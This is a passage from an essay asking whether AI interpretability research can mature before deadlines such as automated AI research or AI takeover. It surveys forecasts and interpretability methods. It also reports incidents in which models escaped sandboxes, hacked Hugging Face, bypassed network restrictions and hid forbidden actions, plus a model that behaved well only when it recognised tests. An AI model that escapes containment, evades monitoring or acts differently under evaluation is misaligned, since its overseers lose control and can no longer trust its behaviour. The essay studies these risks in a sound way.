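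It's hard to tell from predictions alone whether a field has the concept it needs. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Newton's theory was barely more accurate than the old astronomy, which had the planets moving in circles upon circles. Its advantage was that one law covered the planets, falling apples and the tides. The article also describes a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a neural network on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The network very accurately predicted where planets would go. But when the researchers trained it further to work out the forces, its answers were nonsense, and the law of gravity they implied changed with the sample of data.

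An invented example shows how much idea time can matter. Suppose a science needs ten discoveries, each of which depends on the one before. Each takes 3 years of idea time and then 20 rounds of experiments, at 3 months a round. The experiments for one discovery take 5 years, so the total is

10 × (3 + 5) = 80 years

Now suppose that a round takes one day. The 20 rounds take 20 days, or about 0.055 years, and the total becomes

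10 × (3 + 0.055) ≈ 31 years

Experiments are now about 90 times faster, but the science as a whole is only 2.6 times faster. The speedup removes nearly all of the 50 years spent on experiments but none of the 30 years needed for ideas. Making experiments instantaneous would save only about six more months.

The 3 years are as invented as the rest, and the result changes a great deal if some of the assumptions do:

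| Assumption | Idea time (years) | Experiments (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month rounds | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| One-day rounds | 30 | 0.5 | about 31 |
| One-day rounds, four of the ten concepts borrowed from another science | 18 | 0.5 | about 19 |
| One-day rounds, idea time halved | 15 | 0.5 | about 16 |

The last row allows for an indirect effect of fast experiments. Scientists spend part of their idea time on ideas that turn out to be wrong, and a quick test frees them to try something else. If the discoveries didn't have to come in order, ten teams could also work on them at once and finish in about three years.

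### Does interpretability still lack basic concepts?

Adam Shai makes perhaps the best case that it does. He spent over a decade in academic neuroscience, in later years training rats and recording from their brains, before co-founding Simplex, a research organisation that studies AI systems. In an interview with Mahalingam (*Understanding intelligence*, 2025), he says that interpretability has in many ways overtaken neuroscience, but that researchers still don't really know what they are looking for. For instance, they can't say what form an explanation should take when many interacting parts produce intelligent behaviour.

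Shai argues for this in a comment on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 post by Lee Sharkey. Neuroscientists often blame their slow progress on the difficulty of experimenting on brains. If that were the only cause, the same approach should work very well on neural networks, where experiments are easy. Researchers have been trying this for several years, and Shai thinks their progress so far suggests that neuroscience lacks the right framework. He calls this "weak evidence", which seems fair, because a few years is not long and very few people have been working on it. Still, it's the closest we have to a test of whether difficult experiments or a lack of the right ideas held neuroscience back.

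Neuroscientists also dispute the concepts that interpretability shares with their field. In *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* (Middlebrooks, 2026), Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, says that coding, representation and computation are not enough to explain cognition. In December, two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) whether brains "compute" cognition at all. The definition of "circuit" is also a problem within interpretability. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes setting out to explain how training selects circuits, planning to define "circuit" later, and coming to see the definition as the real problem.

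Sharkey is more hopeful. A field is "pre-paradigmatic" if it hasn't yet agreed on its basic concepts and methods, and Sharkey argues that interpretability never was, because it inherited almost all of its concepts from computational neuroscience and early neural network research. These include superposition and the idea that a representation can be spread over many neurons. The sparse autoencoder, which restarted progress in the field around 2022, is based on a method neuroscientists had known since 1996.

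That history is only partly encouraging. By 2016 researchers had noticed neurons in deep networks that responded to unrelated things, and Olah was stressing the difficulty in 2018, so researchers took between four and seven years to pick up an idea that was already in print. Sharkey thinks knowing more neuroscience would have saved some time, but not a huge amount. There may also be little left to borrow from neuroscience. Another commenter with a neuroscience background doubts that many of its theoretical advances between 1990 and 2020 contributed to modern interpretability, and Sharkey thinks interpretability is now the better source of ideas.

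Sharkey also thinks the field is in a new crisis, mainly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. A small sparse autoencoder misses some features, while a large one splits them into pieces, and it's unclear which size is right. His team's proposed solution, parameter decomposition, splits up a network's weights instead of its activity. It looks for components that add up exactly to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any given input should need as few of them as possible. Each component would be a mechanism, and a feature would be whatever in the input activates a mechanism. Sharkey says the method doesn't yet work well enough on large networks to show whether this account is right.

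Shai wasn't convinced this was a new idea. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's argument and thought it worked about as well for the existing approach. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition was never meant to discard most of the old ideas. He agreed that the right framework might still be missing, but guessed it was closer than Shai believed. He said neuroscience's slow progress was no reason to think it must be far away.

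Shai's work may be the best evidence for Sharkey's optimism. He and Paul Riechers, a physicist, used a theory of prediction from physics to work out what shape a network's internal activity should have as it updates its predictions of what comes next. They then trained a small network on simple patterns and found the shape, an intricate fractal, where the theory predicted. The idea already existed in science but was new to interpretability, and they could test it quickly. The test does not show whether the theory explains much about large language models.

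Jack Lindsey, who did a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience, and his colleagues called their field pre-paradigmatic. Yet he leads a team at Anthropic that already monitors the company's production models for internal signs of deception, according to MATS's short profile *Jack Lindsey*. The field's existing concepts are evidently good enough to be worth trying on real systems.

The pessimists are probably right that interpretability lacks at least one basic concept, since even Sharkey accepts that the field's central term has no good definition. But that doesn't show that the field needs ten more concepts in a row, or that each will take years.

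### Causes that biology did not face

Biologists have studied the same species of worm since the 1960s, and a fact about its neurons is as useful now as when they discovered it. But AI companies replace their models within months. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model doesn't generally work on its successor, so researchers have to train a new one and label its features. A general method or a common type of circuit might still be useful after many replacements, but a catalogue of one model's features probably won't be.

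The models also keep growing. In a small example from Olah's note, every vision network he had studied could detect places where a fine texture meets a coarse one, but some of the largest used several more specialised detectors instead of a general one. Someone who knew the smaller networks would recognise these detectors but still have new work to do. Growth also strengthens the doubt Hendrycks and Hiscott raised in AI Frontiers about finding explanations short enough to grasp. Biologists had more time, because human brains haven't changed noticeably since biologists began studying them.

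Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and people can learn from this text some of what they would otherwise need interpretability to find out. The text isn't fully reliable because, as Riechers points out, models sometimes give plausible explanations that don't match their real reasoning. Future models may do more of their reasoning internally, for example by passing their activity through the same layers many times before producing a word. Researchers would then have less text to read and longer chains of internal steps to interpret.

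Such a change could also make some existing results obsolete. testingthewaters expects at least some of Goodfire's findings about neurons to apply to other companies' models, but perhaps only until fully recurrent designs, which feed their own activity back into themselves, become the norm. But brains are recurrent too, and Shai mentions a 2013 method, close to neuroscience, that interpretability researchers have hardly used because it only works on recurrent networks.

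## How much time is there?

People who ask whether interpretability will arrive in time often have different deadlines in mind. If it needs another 20 years, it would be too late for a deadline in 2030 but early for one in 2060. What the science has to achieve also differs with each deadline.

### Three possible deadlines

The *research deadline* is the point at which AI systems do most AI research. New models might then arrive faster than people can study the old ones, and systems whose motives nobody has checked would be designing their successors. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks companies may need to slow down as research becomes automated and monitoring becomes less reliable. To help at this stage, interpretability would have to show whether a model that writes training code or designs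 experiments is cheating or sabotaging the work, and researchers would have to be able to repeat the check quickly on each new model. Anthropic has a goal that roughly meets these requirements. In 2025, Amodei described it as interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems might be enough while people still review the research and can catch some of the others.

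The *handover deadline* is the point at which companies let AI systems make safety decisions that people can no longer check, such as whether the next model is safe to train. Good behaviour is weak evidence that a system can be trusted with this role, because a deceptive system would behave well too. Interpretability would have to justify a great deal of confidence, but only in the system taking over, which could then do much of the remaining research. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the ideal: if an alignment process appears to succeed, its developers should be confident that it has. According to the post, researchers are unlikely to achieve this "to an adequate degree in time".

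The *takeover deadline* is the point at which systems exist that nobody could stop. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems "call the shots" on Earth and anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This is the latest deadline that makes sense, since nobody could act on a discovery made after it. Before then, researchers would have to use interpretability to find a dangerous goal in a system more capable than any they had studied, and their evidence would have to be good enough to persuade a company to hold the system back. Detecting most problems would no longer be enough, because missing one could be fatal.

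### Forecasts of a few years

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By superintelligence he means AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers sooner, within a couple of years and possibly a couple of months, so on his view the research deadline is very close.

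Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI models could barely solve high school competition problems, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects AI research to progress similarly because, like mathematics, it rewards persistence and a talent for connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. One of his examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his who works in AI argues that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, since they had already identified its central mechanism.

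Patel also quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He adds that AI companies mainly want to know which training recipes work, and that deep learning has needed little new theory. This is a good reply for AI development, but it is less reassuring for interpretability, which may need the kind of new concept that Ord doubts AI can supply.

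Paul Christiano has forecast how soon AI might take over. He helped invent the method of training language models from human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he spoke as a private citizen and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of takeover over the same year closer to 10% than to 1%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

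Christiano fears that AI systems will improve AI so quickly that people lose control partway through. He thinks it would be very difficult to slow down at that stage, because companies can't yet protect their models and methods from theft. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AIs will work out a solution along the way. That plan depends on successfully handing the work over to AIs, so people would need some way to tell whether those AIs are trustworthy.

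Even at Christiano's highest estimate, there is about an even chance of no takeover by late 2029. It therefore makes sense to prepare for a takeover within three years without quite predicting one.

Amodei's forecast has moved by only about a year since 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called his "country of geniuses" likely if the trend linking computing power to ability continued for "only a year or two longer", which means 2027 or 2028. If his estimate of 2030 to 2035 for interpretability still stands, the gap between the two dates is now two to eight years.

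### Forecasts of decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but organisations change their routines slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took roughly 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to reorganise buildings and production around it.

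Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that greater intelligence does not automatically make a system more powerful. In their view, a system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. If they are right, the takeover deadline may never arrive, and interpretability can mature alongside the technology, as safety engineering did in other industries.

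The essay came out before the mathematical results that persuaded Patel, but those results don't refute it, because a proof can be finished without any hospital or factory changing how it works. The more serious difficulty is that AI companies use their own models and can adopt a new one immediately. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 its Claude models led over a quarter of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The research deadline could therefore pass inside a few companies while everyone else is still adopting the previous generation of tools.

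AI researchers as a group also expected decades when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their combined forecast, which gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. That 13-year shift in one year, like Patel's change of mind in three months, is a reason not to rely too heavily on anyone's date.

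### Biology's pace with 3, 10 or 30 years left

Suppose interpretability began with *Zoom In* in 2020 and has kept pace with biology since then. It has used up six years of whichever stretch of biology's history it is repeating, and has to fit the rest in before the deadline. If that stretch is the 29 years from the double helix to insulin from bacteria, 23 years remain. To finish in ten years, interpretability would have to go 23/10 = 2.3 times as fast as biology did. The same sum for other intervals gives:

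| Interval in biology | Years left after 2026 | Speed needed, 3 years left | Speed needed, 10 years left | Speed needed, 30 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA to insulin (9 years) | 3 | biology's pace | slower | slower |
| DNA shown to carry heredity to genetic code (22) | 16 | 5 times | 1.6 times | slower |
| Double helix to insulin (29) | 23 | 8 times | 2.3 times | slower |
| Double helix to first CRISPR therapy (70) | 64 | 21 times | 6 times | 2 times |
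| DNA isolated to insulin (113) | 107 | 36 times | 11 times | 4 times |

With three years left, the timescale argument hardly depends on the comparison with biology, because any science that takes longer than that will be late. That includes interpretability on Amodei's own estimate, which begins in 2030. The only interval from biology that fits is the one from recombinant DNA to insulin, and it leaves no time to spare. Applying it to interpretability also means assuming that the field already had a working tool and something like the genetic code in 2020, which is hard to believe.

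With ten years left, much depends on which interval in biology's history is the right comparison. Interpretability could probably go twice as fast as biology did, because its experiments are so much easier, but it may not be able to go eleven times as fast. With 30 years left, it could go more slowly than biology and still match the route from the double helix to insulin. The argument would then hold only if interpretability is much further back, perhaps where Miescher was, or if safety requires something as advanced as gene editing. So the comparison with biology matters most to people who expect AI to develop slowly and least to those who are most alarmed.

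Most people are unsure of the deadline, so progress means raising the chance that interpretability is ready in time. Suppose someone thinks deadlines of 3, 10 and 30 years are equally likely, and that interpretability needs 12 more years. It then has a one-in-three chance of being ready. Cutting the work to 10 years would raise the chance to two in three, but cutting it further to 5 years would add nothing. If the work still took 12 years, moving the middle deadline from 10 years to 12 would also raise the chance to two in three.

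### Attempts to move the deadline

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company slowed down because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early tests suggested that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and advance alignment research. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported that the pause was to last two weeks and covered some of the company's reinforcement learning, which is training by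 trial and reward.

The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running tool-based tasks with its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, the dates given in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later and intervened. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably see this as a success for ordinary controls, although the agent did get past the restrictions. OpenAI decided to abandon the run and start a new one with more alignment work, which may have delayed it more than the 11-day pause did.

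Between the two pauses, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow its rate of improvement. He gave two main reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. His plan begins with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to AI companies. Democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and speed, and try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

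Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn too little about dangerous models from the ones they had then. He compares studying those earlier models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now that researchers have suitable models to study, he believes "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if they spend that time on alignment.

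In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights from theft and to improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

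### Do weeks matter against a gap of years?

Six weeks is about 6% of two years, the smallest gap between Amodei's forecasts. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, or about 3%. Delays at different companies can't be added together, because the deadline arrives when the first company reaches it. Six weeks is long enough to run many experiments on a network, but nobody can count on finding a missing concept in that time.

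Delays would add up if companies repeated them. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety work needs enough time at each stage of development before the next begins. Suppose the deadline is three years away and a company trains a new frontier model every 26 weeks, so that six models remain. With six extra weeks for each, the time becomes

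6 × (26 + 6) = 192 weeks ≈ 3.7 years

which is a gain of about eight months. With an extra 90 days for each, or about 13 weeks, the total is 234 weeks and the gain is 18 months. That is within Amodei's "extra year or two". It is also generous, because his proposed wait would restrict only one use of a new model, and because every leading company would have to comply.

Eighteen months would be far too little if the remaining research has to happen in sequence. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that adding people can't speed up, and whether Anthropic is prepared for a pause of ten years or more. Amodei doesn't want a pause of any length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful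 AI first.

Amodei's critics doubt that companies will choose to delay for long enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's legislative proposals but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a voluntary delay of years seems unlikely.

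Another option is to replace the date with a condition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's later suggestion of shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. If a check required a working interpretability test, AI development would have to wait for interpretability, however long it took. But the proposal leaves open where the first limit lies and what would count as passing, and a company might pass by monitoring a model's behaviour without understanding its internal workings.

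Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a very powerful system, and American companies would have to keep racing no matter how badly their own models were behaving. If he is right, even a few weeks spent on security, as in Anthropic's delay, could make a pause of months or years possible later.

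## How fast has interpretability moved so far?

Interpretability's own results are a better guide to its speed than the comparison with biology's intervals, which assumed that the field has moved at biology's pace since 2020. Its starting date, though, is almost as debatable as biology's. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), goes back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions certain networks could represent. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn neurons that stood for recognisable concepts. By 2014 researchers had found that the early layers of an image network detect edges and that deeper layers detect more complicated patterns. *Zoom In* turned observations like these into a research programme in 2020. It also presented the first example of superposition, though one of the people who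 wrote it now thinks that example was a mistake.

### From image networks to Claude 3 Sonnet, 2020 to 2024

These early results are mainly of historical interest because the models involved are obsolete. *Zoom In* studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about seven million parameters (the numbers set during training). Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced a few of its circuits in detail, such as one that recognises a car from windows above and wheels below. They had much less success elsewhere. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

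Language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Google DeepMind studied Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters. According to AI Frontiers, the researchers needed months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

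Sparse autoencoders spread quickly. Anthropic's 2023 paper applied one to a one-layer model, and by mid-2024, Barez and colleagues write, researchers were using them on models with billions of parameters. Anthropic found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet at that time.

It is harder to say how much of Claude 3 Sonnet those features explain. An autoencoder approximates the model's activity as a sum of directions, which always leaves some error. The DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this error "shows no signs of going away". Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, so the error contains real information about the model. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress largely by how much it reduced the error. It later decided this was a tactical mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to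 be for the features to be useful.

### New tools in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic does not publish, to move from listing features to following the steps between them. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the method describes the computation behind a single prompt, and it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The field had gone from tracing a few circuits in a small image network to tracing some of the computation in a commercial language model.

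Two methods from 2026 are meant to show what a model is representing at a given moment, without tracing every step of its computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to describe a piece of internal activity in ordinary English, and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the original activity. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means.

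The second method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model turns the activity in its final layer into a score for every possible next word by multiplying it by a matrix W. An older trick, the logit lens, applies W to the activity h of an earlier layer to see which words come out. This works only so far as the earlier layer stores concepts in the same format as the last one. The J-lens adds a matrix J that translates between them:

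scores = W · J · h

Each entry of J is a slope that measures how fast one number in the final layer changes as one number in the earlier layer rises slightly. These slopes vary between texts, so the researchers average them over many texts and positions. The words with the highest scores are those the model is poised to use, even if it never writes them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when people ask Claude what it is thinking about, its answers match what the lens shows.

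The averaging is also the method's main weakness. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a slope is accurate only near the point where it was measured, while the lens applies one average slope everywhere. Suppose raising a number in the earlier layer makes the word "bank" more likely in half of all texts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half. The average slope is zero, so the lens shows no connection to "bank" even though the number affects the word's likelihood in every text.

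In August, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) showed that the lens favours words the model is about to produce, and that it improves considerably if researchers use only the 10 to 20% of positions with the most influence. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented a version that sorts activity into clusters, computes a separate J for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Researchers had therefore identified a flaw in the lens and partly fixed it within three months of its introduction, far faster than anything in the history of the microscope.

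The lens was meant to explain only part of a model's processing. Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts it finds as a privileged set on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". If they are right, the set includes the concepts a model uses for deliberate reasoning, which safety researchers would probably want to examine first.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that the returns on years of investment in interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get less money. Their article reviews the methods in turn. Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, generates pictures that strongly activate a neuron, but most of the pictures are too strange to interpret unless someone selects the good ones. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, yet some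 of them barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different dataset.

These disappointments are real, but the list is slightly unfair. Barez and colleagues class saliency maps as a separate approach from mechanistic interpretability. In the BERT, Chinchilla and sparse autoencoder cases, researchers reported the problems with their own work within a year or two, which is a healthier sign for the field than if outsiders had needed to find them.

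Still, the DeepMind team came to a similar view of efforts to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025 it announced that it had moved away from this work, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by the field's progress on it, including its own. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts compensate, which hides what the first part was doing. Another is that models now act over many steps and use outside tools, while most interpretability methods suit short texts.

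The team's experience with sparse autoencoders had been particularly discouraging. The team expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary detectors, but they mostly didn't. The features were also little help in making models forget dangerous knowledge. They were, however, good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

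The team's favourite example of what to do instead comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite all the work that had gone into them. Hendrycks and Hiscott could also count the result as a success for their side, since they recommend finding and adjusting broad characteristics in this way.

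The DeepMind team doesn't want everyone to stop trying to understand whole networks, which it calls one bet among several. In a comment on the essay, a long-standing critic thanked Nanda for saying openly what most people do quietly, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

Anthropic's interpretability team long treated complete understanding as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that this has changed substantially over the past year. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside studies of model cognition at different levels of detail.

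Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand for explanations than with disappointment. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. Their written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to why they act as they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

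Neither decision proves that full understanding is out of reach. A team that thinks it has only a few years will drop slow projects even when they are going well, and DeepMind's team thinks very powerful AI is likely enough within two to five years to favour work that pays off in that time. But the decisions may well make the pessimists' forecast more accurate, because the missing concepts will probably take longer to find if two of the world's best-equipped groups put fewer people on the deep questions.

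### Are most neurons understandable after all?

While the laboratories were lowering their ambitions, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, concluded that the original problem was much easier than anyone had thought. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

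A pole is one side of a neuron. In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron adds

activation × w

to a list of numbers that every layer reads from and writes to, called the residual stream. The direction w is fixed by training. A positive activation adds w and a negative one subtracts it, so the same neuron can do one thing on its positive side and another on its negative side. Cammarata counts the two sides separately. If they were independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and many of those would have two jobs altogether.

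The figure also depends on the threshold below which the auditor ignores activations. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and the neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general. In the sets that Cammarata examined closely, about 97% of cases were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, but those samples were small. Mistakes in the tools also affect the figure. One tool reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

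Someone also has to decide what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, and Cammarata has watched the process happen in training. But an imaginative person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so the 90% figure needs support from tests that don't require anyone to judge whether two jobs are related.

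In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with a simulation based on the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage in places where the neuron fires strongly, but the figure leaves out weak activity. Both tests are much better than asking whether a label sounds right. The researchers accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

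Weak neuron activity may not matter much. When Goodfire removed the weakest 92.2% of a model's neuron activations for each word, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that this figure comes from only one model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each word, and that the test left out one block that is always active. inneratom-ai measured what share of their neurons 23 open models must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons for every word, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's test. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many per word as the smallest. Explaining a larger model's answer would therefore involve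 more neurons, however clear each one was.

Research from outside Goodfire supports Cammarata's findings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measurement differs from Cammarata's because a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions and still pass this test. It also relies on the J-lens to interpret what the neuron adds, so it inherits some of the lens's faults.

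With these results, the record since 2020 looks like this:

| Year | Method | Model | What researchers could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Tracing circuits by hand | InceptionV1, about 7 million parameters | A few circuits, and almost no neurons in the last layer |
| 2023 | Automatic neuron descriptions | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | About 1.7% of neurons |
| 2023 | Circuit analysis | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Part of one task |
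| 2024 | Sparse autoencoders | Claude 3 Sonnet, size unpublished | Over 30 million features, with a persistent error |
| 2025 | Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | Some of the computation on about a quarter of prompts |
| 2026 | Jacobian lens | Claude models, sizes unpublished | Concepts a model is poised to put into words |
| 2026 | Neuron audits | Qwen3-32B, 32 billion | One main job for about 90% of neuron poles |

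The models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the increase doesn't represent fifty-fold progress in three years. Only the entries for Chinchilla and circuit tracing measure how well researchers could explain something a model did, and in both cases the explanation was far from complete. Knowing what each neuron does doesn't by itself explain how the neurons work together.

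The choice of test texts also matters. testingthewaters notes that this research was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that works on ordinary text might fail in those situations, as the BERT neuron's description did when the dataset changed.

### A false start or a quick correction?

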